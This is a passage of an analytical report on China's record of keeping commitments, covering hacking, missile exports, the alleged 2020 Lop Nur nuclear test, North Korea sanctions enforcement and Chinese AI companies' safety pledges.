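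The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, and at least one group replaced its tools after a report exposed them. According to the 2018 indictment, the campaign against computer service companies began around 2014, so it was under way while FireEye's figures were falling. Hacking therefore probably declined less than it appeared to, because some of it shifted to better-hidden methods and from the military to civilian intelligence.

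China and the United States began a trade war in 2018. Relations worsened sharply, and Beijing then had less to gain from keeping a promise to Washington. That might explain an increase in hacking after 2018, but not the Trimble theft in early 2016 or the service-company campaign.

### Missile promises in return for sanctions relief

The United States, Japan, Canada and four West European countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, as well as the parts and technology for making them. The U.S. State Department describes it as a voluntary arrangement with no regime-wide provisions for compliance or verification. China is not a member, but it has made several separate promises to the United States.

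| Period | What the United States did | What China promised or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991–1992 | Sanctioned two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan, then lifted the sanctions | Promised to observe the MTCR's guidelines and limits |
| 1993–1994 | Imposed new sanctions over technology for the M-11 missile, then lifted them | Promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of exceeding the limits |
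| November 2000 | Found that Chinese organizations had helped Pakistan and Iran, but waived sanctions on them | Promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons |
| 2001–2002 | Sanctioned a Chinese company over missile parts for Pakistan | Published export-control rules and a list of restricted items |

The first promise left room for argument about the M-11. China's published figures gave it a range of about 280 kilometres with a payload of 800 kilograms, just below the 300-kilometre limit. With a lighter payload of 500 kilograms, it could exceed that limit. The word "inherently" in the 1994 promise closed this loophole. The promises were less clear about parts and technology, many of which also have civilian uses, until China published its own list in 2002.

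American intelligence concluded that China had delivered complete M-11s to Pakistan in late 1992, a few months after its first written promise. Beijing denied breaking its word. It was also furious that President George H. W. Bush had agreed that September to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. It considered the sale a breach of an American promise to reduce arms sales to Taiwan, and may have sent the missiles in retaliation. Shipping complete ballistic missiles would have needed high-level approval, so weak control over exporters is a poor explanation.

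The government's role in later cases is less clear. In 2003 the United States sanctioned Norinco, a large state-owned arms company, over missile-related sales to Iran. State ownership makes Beijing responsible for supervising Norinco, but does not prove that leaders approved each sale. Private traders were also involved. The best known is Li Fangwei, also called Karl Lee, a businessman from Dalian. The US Treasury sanctioned his company in 2006, and in 2014 federal prosecutors announced charges against him, accusing him of supplying Iran's missile programme through a network of front companies.

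Beijing could have investigated Li once Washington had named him, even if an unknown trader might have escaped notice in China's huge export industry. If his trade continued for years after 2006, as prosecutors alleged, it looks much more like a tolerated breach than an enforcement gap. The 2002 rules were still an improvement because they gave Chinese officials a legal basis for stopping exports. The later cases mostly involved parts, materials and technology rather than complete missiles.

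The repeated bargains also gave China an incentive to sell missile technology, because it could accept sanctions for a while and then exchange a new promise for their removal. Washington was lifting sanctions partly in return for restraint that China had already promised.

### The halt to nuclear tests and the accusation of 2026

China has observed a declared moratorium on nuclear tests since July 1996. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary by praising China's restraint and reliability. The United States had already accused China of secretly breaking the moratorium.

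On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", including one on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he did not give a yield for the 2020 test (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said the Chinese military had hidden its testing because it knew the explosions violated test-ban commitments.

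The accusation went much further than earlier American findings. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the State Department said in 2019 that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not conclude that China had broken the ban. In April 2025, almost five years after the alleged explosion, the department publicly reported no new issues with testing moratoria, though it remained concerned about Chinese secrecy. Washington may have had classified evidence at the time or reinterpreted old data since.

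Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* (2026) reports that he later called it a single blast, unlike mining or an earthquake. Mining blasts usually consist of many charges fired in quick succession.

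### What the seismic evidence can show

A country can hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock waves that reach the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study, which found that this technique, called decoupling, can make an explosion look up to 70 times smaller in a salt cavity and 20 to 40 times smaller in hard rock. A 300-ton test in hard rock could therefore look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

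CTBTO (2026), which runs the international monitoring network, said on 6 February that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. In a second statement on 17 February, CTBTO (2026) said the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not show what had caused them. The published coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, although weak signals are hard to locate. Yeaw described only one explosion, which would leave the other event unexplained.

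NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region. The wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR for *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that a natural event was still possible, because the signal was weak and was recorded at only one station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

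Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, looked for events that the network's routine analysis had missed. The method compares new signals with recordings of known events in the same area, which helps to detect weak signals in background noise. It found 30 possible events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work. The alleged test, at 09:18 UTC, seems to fall within those hours. Kitov did the work without knowing the alleged time, and nobody had reviewed the computer's results by hand, so the results neither identify a test nor rule one out.

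Satellite images don't settle the matter either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images from March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change around the northern test tunnels. But a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as suited to decoupling, a way of muffling an explosion, because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock, which muffles explosions less well.

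China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Li relied on the CTBTO's first statement. That statement doesn't rule out a small test, because the network might not identify one below 500 tonnes. Li's suspicion about American motives is reasonable, since Trump had called for testing "on an equal basis" in October 2025, but it has no bearing on what happened in 2020. No other government had confirmed the accusation when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared on 17 February.

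### Is China legally bound not to test?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as quoted by the American broadcaster KRDO. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Until then, nobody can use it to demand an inspection of Lop Nur.

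Signing can still create a weaker duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. One view is that any nuclear explosion defeats the purpose of a test ban. The opposing view is that one tiny test would not prevent China from obeying the treaty later, and that Article 18 should not impose the whole ban on countries that have declined to ratify it for thirty years. The State Department uses "adherence", its term for political commitments, when discussing China's moratorium.

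The promise not to test is clear enough for large explosions but less clear for very small ones. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the text does not define a nuclear test, and that the line between a permitted experiment and a tiny explosion is technically hard to draw. A test with a yield of several hundred tons would break the promise on any reasonable reading.

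### Applying the test to the three promises

| Question | Commercial hacking | Missile exports | Alleged 2020 nuclear test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What exactly did the text require? | No state theft of business secrets to help companies, though other spying was allowed | No missiles above the limits, with less clarity about parts | No nuclear explosions, though the smallest are hard to define |
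| Who gained? | Chinese companies, and perhaps the armed forces | Arms companies and traders, and China's relations with Pakistan | The armed forces, if it happened |
| Could Beijing have seen the breach with the means it had? | Yes, if its intelligence service took part | Yes for complete missiles, but less easily for parts | Yes, if it happened |
| Were official reports false? | China owed no regular reports, but its denials were false if the charges are true | China owed no regular reports, but its denial about the M-11s was probably false | The denial was false, if it happened |
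| What happened after exposure? | Beijing denied the charges | Beijing made new promises and later tightened its rules | Beijing denied the test and later discussed visits to nuclear sites |
| Did the conduct return? | Yes, by the American account | Yes, mostly as parts and technology | Unknown |

If the charges in the 2018 indictment are true, deliberate evasion best explains the hacking it describes, because an intelligence service is part of the central state. That explanation is less certain for hackers like those at Boyusec. FireEye found that Chinese groups included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as government units, and doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. If officials knew about a contractor's thefts and let them continue, that would be a tolerated breach, and it might also count as "knowingly" supporting the thefts.

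The M-11 deliveries also look like deliberate evasion. Beijing could have defended them openly under its narrow reading of the limits, but it denied them. The later missile cases range from weak enforcement to tolerated breaches, depending on what officials knew about each exporter.

If the 2020 test took place as DiNanno described, it was deliberate evasion by the military. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that a safety experiment could instead have accidentally produced a nuclear explosion, as some American experiments did in the 1950s. In that case China would have broken its promise by accident and then hidden the fact.

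Better evidence may yet emerge. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported that the two governments had also been holding quiet talks about China's nuclear arsenal. Officials discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that China reportedly raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). This is more encouraging than China's cancelled meetings about biological weapons. But a laboratory tour would reveal little about an explosion at Lop Nur six years earlier unless the visitors could also see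 the tunnels there and records of the event.

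## Sanctions on North Korea

The UN sanctions on North Korea bind China much more firmly than its informal pledges on hacking, missile exports and nuclear tests. They are also an unusually good test of whether China's lapses come from weak controls or from choice, because Beijing has enforced them strictly at some times and loosely at others, and trade figures, satellite images and photographs of ships show roughly when.

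### Rules that China voted for

Every UN member must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. As a permanent member of the Council, China can veto any resolution, but it voted for all the sanctions the Council imposed on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. The early sanctions concentrated on weapons, while those of 2016 and 2017 also restricted ordinary trade to cut off money for nuclear bombs and missiles.

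| Subject | Main limit |
| --- | --- |
| Coal | Partial limits from 2016, then a complete ban on North Korean exports from August 2017 |
| Seafood | Ban on North Korean exports from August 2017 |
| Textiles | Ban on North Korean exports from September 2017 |
| Refined oil | No more than 500,000 barrels a year to North Korea from 2018 |
| Crude oil | No more than 4 million barrels, or 525,000 tonnes, a year to North Korea |
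| Workers | All North Koreans earning money abroad to return home by 22 December 2019 |

The last and toughest resolution, number 2397, passed on 22 December 2017. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The resolution cut the annual cap on refined oil products, such as petrol and diesel, by 75 per cent, according to the US Mission to the UN's *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017). The Council had set the earlier cap only three months before. It also told suppliers to report their deliveries of refined oil every 30 days.

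These are deep commitments in Downs and colleagues' sense, because China would not have given up this trade on its own. They also depend almost entirely on China, which accounted for 98.2 per cent of North Korea's trade in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026).

### The collapse in trade after 2017

Enforcement was weak before 2017, partly because the rules themselves were weak. In March 2016 the Council banned North Korean coal exports but allowed sales for "livelihood purposes", which it did not define. Chinese customs data show that coal imports from North Korea then rose, to about 22.5 million tonnes for the year. Beijing was openly using a loophole in a resolution it had helped to negotiate, so the increase looks like central policy.

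In February 2017 Beijing suspended coal imports from North Korea for the rest of the year, and that August the Security Council closed the loophole. North Korea exported goods worth $1.77 billion in 2017. The Korea Times reports that the country's exports of $469 million in 2025 were the highest since 2017, so they must have fallen by more than 70 per cent in 2018. According to Chinese customs data, China's imports from North Korea fell by about 88 per cent that year.

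Some of this trade probably continued unrecorded. But most of the fall was real, because the coal smuggling that investigators found in 2019 was worth about $550 million a year, less than half of the trade that had disappeared from the records.

Beijing had strong reasons to enforce sanctions strictly in 2017. North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear bomb that September and an intercontinental missile in November. The United States was threatening war and had begun to punish Chinese companies that dealt with North Korea. Xi had not yet met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un.

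Relations improved in 2018, when Kim visited Beijing in March and met Trump in June. Xi went to Pyongyang in June 2019, and by then smuggling was growing quickly. The main evidence comes from the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions for the Council. 38 North's *Takeaways From the UN Panel of Experts Report* (2020) gives the Panel's estimate that North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth $370 million, from January to August 2019. Three-quarters of it left between May and August. A large trade in sand also began in May, according to FDD (2020), a Washington think tank that favours tough sanctions. A UN member state tracked 92 Chinese-flagged barges that loaded sand in North Korea and sailed to Chinese ports.

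The timing suggests that Beijing relaxed its enforcement as relations improved. But talks between the United States and North Korea stalled in February 2019, which gave Pyongyang more reason to smuggle regardless of what Beijing did. The relaxation was also partial, since the coal trade in 2019 ran at about a quarter of the 2016 rate by weight.

### What the recovery in trade includes

North Korea sealed its border in early 2020 to keep out Covid-19, so the slump in trade that followed is little evidence about Chinese enforcement. Smuggling also fell, and the UN Panel of Experts found that coal shipments had largely stopped by late July 2020.

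Recorded trade has since returned to its earlier level. The figures for 2023 and 2024 below come from NK News' *North Korea records $2.2B in trade with China in 2024* (2025), and the others from AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). Both used Chinese customs data.

| Period | Recorded trade between China and North Korea |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | $2.79 billion |
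| 2023 | $2.3 billion |
| 2024 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $2.74 billion |
| January to October 2026 | $2.53 billion |

These totals can rise without any breach. Nearly $2 billion of the trade in 2026 was Chinese exports, including 47,900 tonnes of wheat flour. China's imports reached $73.5 million in April 2026, the most in a month since late 2017. But Ji (2026), in *Tungsten and eyelashes*, found that about 60 per cent of them were tungsten, wigs and false eyelashes, which the Council has not banned.

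China's customs data for August 2026 include leisure goods that the sanctions probably forbid, according to *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August* (Sokolin and Hou, 2026). If the sanctions do forbid them, China's own published statistics record a breach. Recent visitors to Pyongyang also told Reuters that Chinese car brands were everywhere, although resolution 2397 bans vehicle sales to North Korea. Some of the cars may have come through other countries.

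A new bridge over the Yalu River opened in October 2026 after standing idle for 12 years. Satellite images show dozens of heavy trucks there, but not what they carry. Joung Eun-lee, a South Korean researcher, told Reuters that large joint projects would remain difficult without sanctions relief, which suggests that the sanctions still restrain China to some extent.

### Coal barges and fuel tankers

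Smugglers often move cargo between ships at sea, so that the vessel reaching port is not the one that left North Korea. They also switch off their ships' tracking signals. Asia Times reported that in 2019 North Korean ships transferred much of their coal to Chinese barges, which often carried it up the Yangtze. Another 47 shipments between May and August went directly to ports on Hangzhou Bay, near Shanghai, on barges that were probably also Chinese. 38 North's *North Korea Using Barges to Move Cargos Other Than Sand, Coal* (2021) reports that North Korea was not known to have any such barges in its own fleet, and that the Panel identified them as Chinese in origin.

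Some of the trade took place in plain view. According to the Indian news site Udayavani, the UN Panel of Experts published a photograph of several North Korean ships loaded with coal and anchored near the Chinese port of Lianyungang. NK News, citing an unpublished draft, reported that after a pause at the start of the pandemic, North Korea made at least 33 coal shipments between late March and early May 2020, mostly to Chinese waters and buyers. In the summary of its published report, the Panel referred only to "waters of another Member State" (UN Panel of Experts, 2020).

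By contrast, the United States estimated that fuel deliveries to North Korea exceeded the annual cap. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) describes how the United States counted tanker deliveries from January to October 2019. Because it could not tell how full each tanker was, it calculated several possibilities. The deliveries came to almost three times the cap if the tankers were a third full, and almost eight times if they were completely full.

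China said it needed more evidence. When 43 countries submitted a similar report in 2020, China and Russia replied that it relied on assumptions and estimates, according to the UN Panel of Experts. It did, but the 2019 deliveries would have stayed within the cap only if the tankers had arrived no more than about one-eighth full, and few shipowners would take such a risk for so little fuel.

China and Russia had reported supplying about 409,000 barrels in 2019, below the cap. China's figure may have been accurate for authorized exports, because some of the smuggled fuel came from other countries' ships. The tanker Yun Hong 8, for example, took on fuel from South Korean and Indian vessels in the East China Sea and called at the North Korean port of Nampo at least ten times.

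The Yun Hong 8 sailed under the Chinese flag. When the Panel asked China about the ship, China replied that a "serious lack of accuracy" in the information made it hard to investigate. But the Panel's report gives the ship's name and radio identity number. The crew had also told a foreign patrol, which hailed them in Mandarin, that their home port was in Zhejiang province. With these details, China could at least have checked its own shipping records.

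### Workers who stayed and workers who arrived

China knew it was required to send North Korean workers home. In December 2019, six days before the deadline, China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have cancelled that requirement and the bans on seafood and textiles. The Security Council did not adopt it.

China had two years before the deadline to send North Korean workers home. North Korea closed its border a few weeks after the deadline, which gave China a reasonable excuse for not sending workers home during the pandemic, but not for admitting new ones. The Korea Daily's *North Korea dispatches 500 workers to China for first time since pandemic* describes 500 workers who arrived through the Hunchun customs checkpoint over two days in August 2024. Daily NK, a news site that relies on anonymous sources near the border, reported that about 1,000 workers crossed into Dandong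 over five days in April 2026 to work in clothing and food factories.

Each of these reports depends on one unnamed person. Evidence of a larger pattern comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that replaced the Panel. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Koreans work in China. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The width of the first range shows how little outsiders know about the total. The team used press reports as well as government information, so its findings are not fully independent of the stories about Hunchun and Dandong.

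The money North Koreans earn working abroad matters to their country's weapons programmes. The MSMT estimates that these workers earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025 across all host countries. Even the low figure is close to the total value of North Korea's recorded goods exports that year.

Chinese authorities can find North Korean workers when they want to. On 30 September 2024, they sent home about 120 from a garment factory in Dandong, according to Daily NK's *China deports 120 North Korean workers, straining ties with Pyongyang* (2024). In another case, they expelled more than 100 from one factory and rejected the owner's appeal, according to The Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations*. An anonymous source said officials could have overlooked the incident that led to that expulsion.

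These expulsions may have reflected Beijing's displeasure with Pyongyang's growing closeness to Russia. In July 2024 a report claimed that China had demanded the return of every North Korean worker for this reason. China dismissed the report as fiction, according to The Asia Business Daily. Local attitudes may also have played a part, since the buses reached Hunchun only a month before the Dandong expulsion and the two cities are in different provinces.

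### Bankers and computer workers

UN rules also bar North Korean banks from operating abroad, and the Panel found that North Korea evaded this ban mainly through intermediaries. In 2020 American prosecutors charged 28 North Koreans and five Chinese citizens with moving at least $2.5 billion through front companies for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. The prosecutors said the bank had secret branches in China and several other countries.

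Computer workers are a newer source of income. They use stolen or bought identities to get well-paid remote jobs, often with foreign companies. Teams of them live in China and about 40 other countries, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). Daily NK reported that about 100 young men moved to a new base in Dandong as relations between Beijing and Pyongyang warmed.

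By July 2026 the MSMT had credited Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina with meaningful action against such workers, but not China. China may have acted without telling a US-led group of governments, so its absence from the list is only weak evidence that it did not act.

These breaches differ in how much Chinese officials had to know.

| Breach | What Chinese officials had to know |
| --- | --- |
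| Transfers between ships on the open sea | Nothing, unless their patrols were looking |
| North Korean coal ships waiting near Chinese ports | Port or coast guard officers could see the ships |
| Coal barges unloading in China | Port officials could see the coal, but forged papers could hide where it came from |
| Factory workers crossing the border in groups | Border officers had to let them in, and could easily guess why they had come |
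| Bankers and computer workers | Border officers had to let them in, but might not know what work they did |

The evidence that Beijing knew about sanctions violations is strongest for North Korean factory workers. China's customs and border services answer to the central government, unlike the local environmental inspectors who missed so much CFC-11. A bribed officer might admit a few people, but it is hard to believe that thousands could enter in a year without Beijing finding out.

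### Vetoes and the end of the UN panel

In May 2022, after North Korea had resumed testing intercontinental missiles, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have lowered the limits on oil exports to the country. The other 13 members of the Council voted for the draft, but the veto left the old limits in force. The veto is hard to reconcile with resolution 2397, in which the Council, with China's vote, had decided to restrict oil exports further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. China could argue that the clause committed the Council as a body and set no new figure, so each member remained free to vote against a particular draft.

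China and Russia accuse the United States of raising tensions and of offering North Korea too little incentive to join disarmament talks. They have argued for easing sanctions because of their effect on ordinary people, and have blocked Security Council statements about missile launches, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts, and China abstained. The Panel's mandate ran out on 30 April. That October, the United States and ten of its allies and partners set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) notes that the Panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, who could challenge a finding before publication. In the 2020 report, for example, "a couple of experts" objected to how the Panel converted tonnes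 of oil into barrels. The new team can write more bluntly, but Beijing can dismiss its reports more easily, and Security Council Report says some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the Panel's authority.

A human rights group in Seoul says the coal trade has grown faster since Russia's veto. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that the group counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. But the count includes ships that carry other goods, and it would also rise if satellites photographed the ports more often. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea shipped about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025. The group calls this a "bare minimum", but it is less than half of what the Panel reported for eight months of 2019. The trade may well have recovered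 since the pandemic, but there is no good evidence that it has passed its 2019 level.

Ship-tracking data support the group's claim a little better. Sanctioned ships made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019. South Korean intelligence also suspects that sellers forge papers to pass the coal off as Russian, which would make the coal harder for honest Chinese customs officers to stop.

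### Capacity or choice?

China cut its recorded imports from North Korea by almost 90% within a year, using the same ports and border posts that workers later passed through. Lack of capacity is therefore probably not the main reason for the later breaches. It is most plausible as an explanation for shipping, because a customs officer can turn back a coal train much more easily than a coast guard can check every barge on the Yangtze. It might explain part of the coal trade in 2019, but not the workers who crossed by the busload.

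Demand for cheap labour from factories in the border provinces probably contributed. But if Beijing knew about the workers and did nothing, it tolerated the breach. It may even have approved the arrivals, which would be deliberate evasion, because China says it implements the sanctions. No public document shows which is true.

Enforcement also seems to vary with Beijing's relations with Pyongyang. It was strict in 2017, when relations were bad, and looser in 2019, when they had improved. Chinese authorities expelled some workers in 2024, while relations were cool. Kim and Xi met in Beijing in September 2025, and two months later trade reached its highest monthly level in six years, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea’s trade with China reaches 6-year high*. These are only a few episodes, and the reopening of the border explains some of the rise in trade. But they fit a choice by Beijing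 much better than a constant lack of inspectors, which would not change with diplomatic relations.

China has stopped pressing North Korea in public about its weapons. In November 2026, when a reporter asked about a missile test that broke UN resolutions, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the countries concerned to face the root causes of the problem and seek a political settlement, Sputnik reported. When Kim Jong Un made a state visit to Beijing in December, neither country's state media mentioned his nuclear programme, according to The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026).

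### What China did not promise

The UN resolutions are meant to stop North Korea's weapons programmes. They do not commit China to bringing down the North Korean government, and they allow the country to buy food, medicine and a limited amount of oil. The Irish Times' *Kim Jong-un’s Beijing visit is important for both China and North Korea* (2026) argues that China's essential interest is the survival of the North Korean state. China can pursue that interest by selling permitted goods such as flour, so critics are wrong to treat any growth in trade as a violation.

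This defence does not cover coal or workers. China voted to ban both, knowing how much North Korea depended on the income. If Beijing later decided that the bans threatened North Korea's stability, it could ask the Council to lift them. In December 2019 it tried to get the ban on workers lifted, but not the ban on coal. The Council did not agree, so both bans still bound China.

China's interest in North Korea's survival helps explain why its enforcement changed. In 2017 Beijing wanted to punish Kim for his tests and reduce the risk of an American attack. Once that danger had passed, Beijing had less to gain from strict enforcement, which still weakened a neighbour it wanted to keep stable.

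## AI safety commitments already made by Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies have been signing safety pledges since 2024, and outsiders can check parts of them. The Chinese government's own promises about AI are recent and mostly impossible to check. The company pledges require little and don't come from the state, but they are the most direct evidence available of how well promises about AI safety are kept in China.

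### What the Seoul signatories promised

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organizations signed, and the only Chinese one was Zhipu (now Z.ai). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies too. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added more Chinese companies, including the developer MiniMax, to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025.

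AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds, which are levels of risk the company would consider intolerable, and explain what the company will do if a model reaches one. For example, a company might decide that none of its models should give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It would then test each new model for that ability and hold back any that had it until its safeguards worked.

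In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. No other public promise by Chinese companies comes as close to a limit on AI development. But outsiders can't judge whether a company is keeping this promise unless it discloses its thresholds.

### Who published a framework

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, names three Chinese signatories without a framework: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai still had none when evidence collection ended in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

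The other signatories did better. METR's list implies that 12 of the 17 non-Chinese companies had published a framework. Of the other five, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published one, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. Some of the 12 frameworks were late or incomplete. Just after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise.

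Three Chinese companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. MiniMax appeared on the list only three days before the deadline, which was a good excuse in February 2025 but a poor one by the end of the year. Lack of expertise is also a poor excuse. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with its own red lines, along with tests of 18 models. The companies could have adapted that framework.

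Publishing a framework also demands fairly little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and found that a company combining its peers' best practices would reach only 54 per cent. That was three times the median, which implies a median of about 18 per cent. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

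The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. These changes do not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which let companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why, but they affect the part of the frameworks most likely to slow a company down. The Chinese signatories had published no frameworks, so they had no published pledges to weaken.

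### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released a separate set of commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge because some of the wording is similar, but the Chinese pledge is weaker.

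| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu, later joined by MiniMax and 01.AI | 17 companies at first, 22 by July 2025 |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Have experts try to make the model misbehave before each release or update |
| Limits | Set thresholds, and stop if the risk can't be kept below them | Set "realistic safety risk baselines", with no promise to stop |
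| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
| Penalty for failure | None | None |

Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen red lines as too restrictive because it was counting on AI to boost the economy. A Chinese company can comply fully with the industry pledge without ever holding back a model, which makes the pledge a shallow commitment in Downs and colleagues' terms.

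A revised version followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It added promises to cooperate internationally and to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) pointed out that the new text did not define these "frontier" risks and no longer mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round, but the evidence is mixed. The text of the announcement by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that led the work, lists no companies. Concordia AI found a new official website on which five companies had joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. A reader's comment under Elmgren and colleagues' article says that DeepSeek disclosed that same month how it had carried out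 the first pledge. DeepSeek may not have joined the new version, but there is no sign that it withdrew from the old one.

### How well companies have kept the industry pledge

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, reports that 31 of them (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine (1.1 per cent) had one by launch.

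These percentages probably make the companies look worse than they are. The count starts almost four years before the pledge. It also seems to give every release equal weight, so a developer that published results for its best model but not for a dozen smaller versions would score badly. The pledge requires companies to test their models but not to publish the results, so they could have complied in private.

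But the companies did promise to tell the public about potential risks, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, or 95 per cent. Seven of the nine developers had signed the pledge, counting ByteDance, whose cloud business signed. For models released since December 2024, publishing nothing about safety is hard to reconcile with that promise.

The companies also promised to set up specialized teams to assess risks. In September 2026, Reuters reported that firms including Alibaba and Z.ai had begun to build internal safety evaluation teams, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Both had signed the pledge 21 months earlier. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with safety work by both its model developers and its security team, so the new team may be an expansion of existing work. In the Reuters report, Singer said American developers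 did considerably more voluntary safety testing than Chinese ones.

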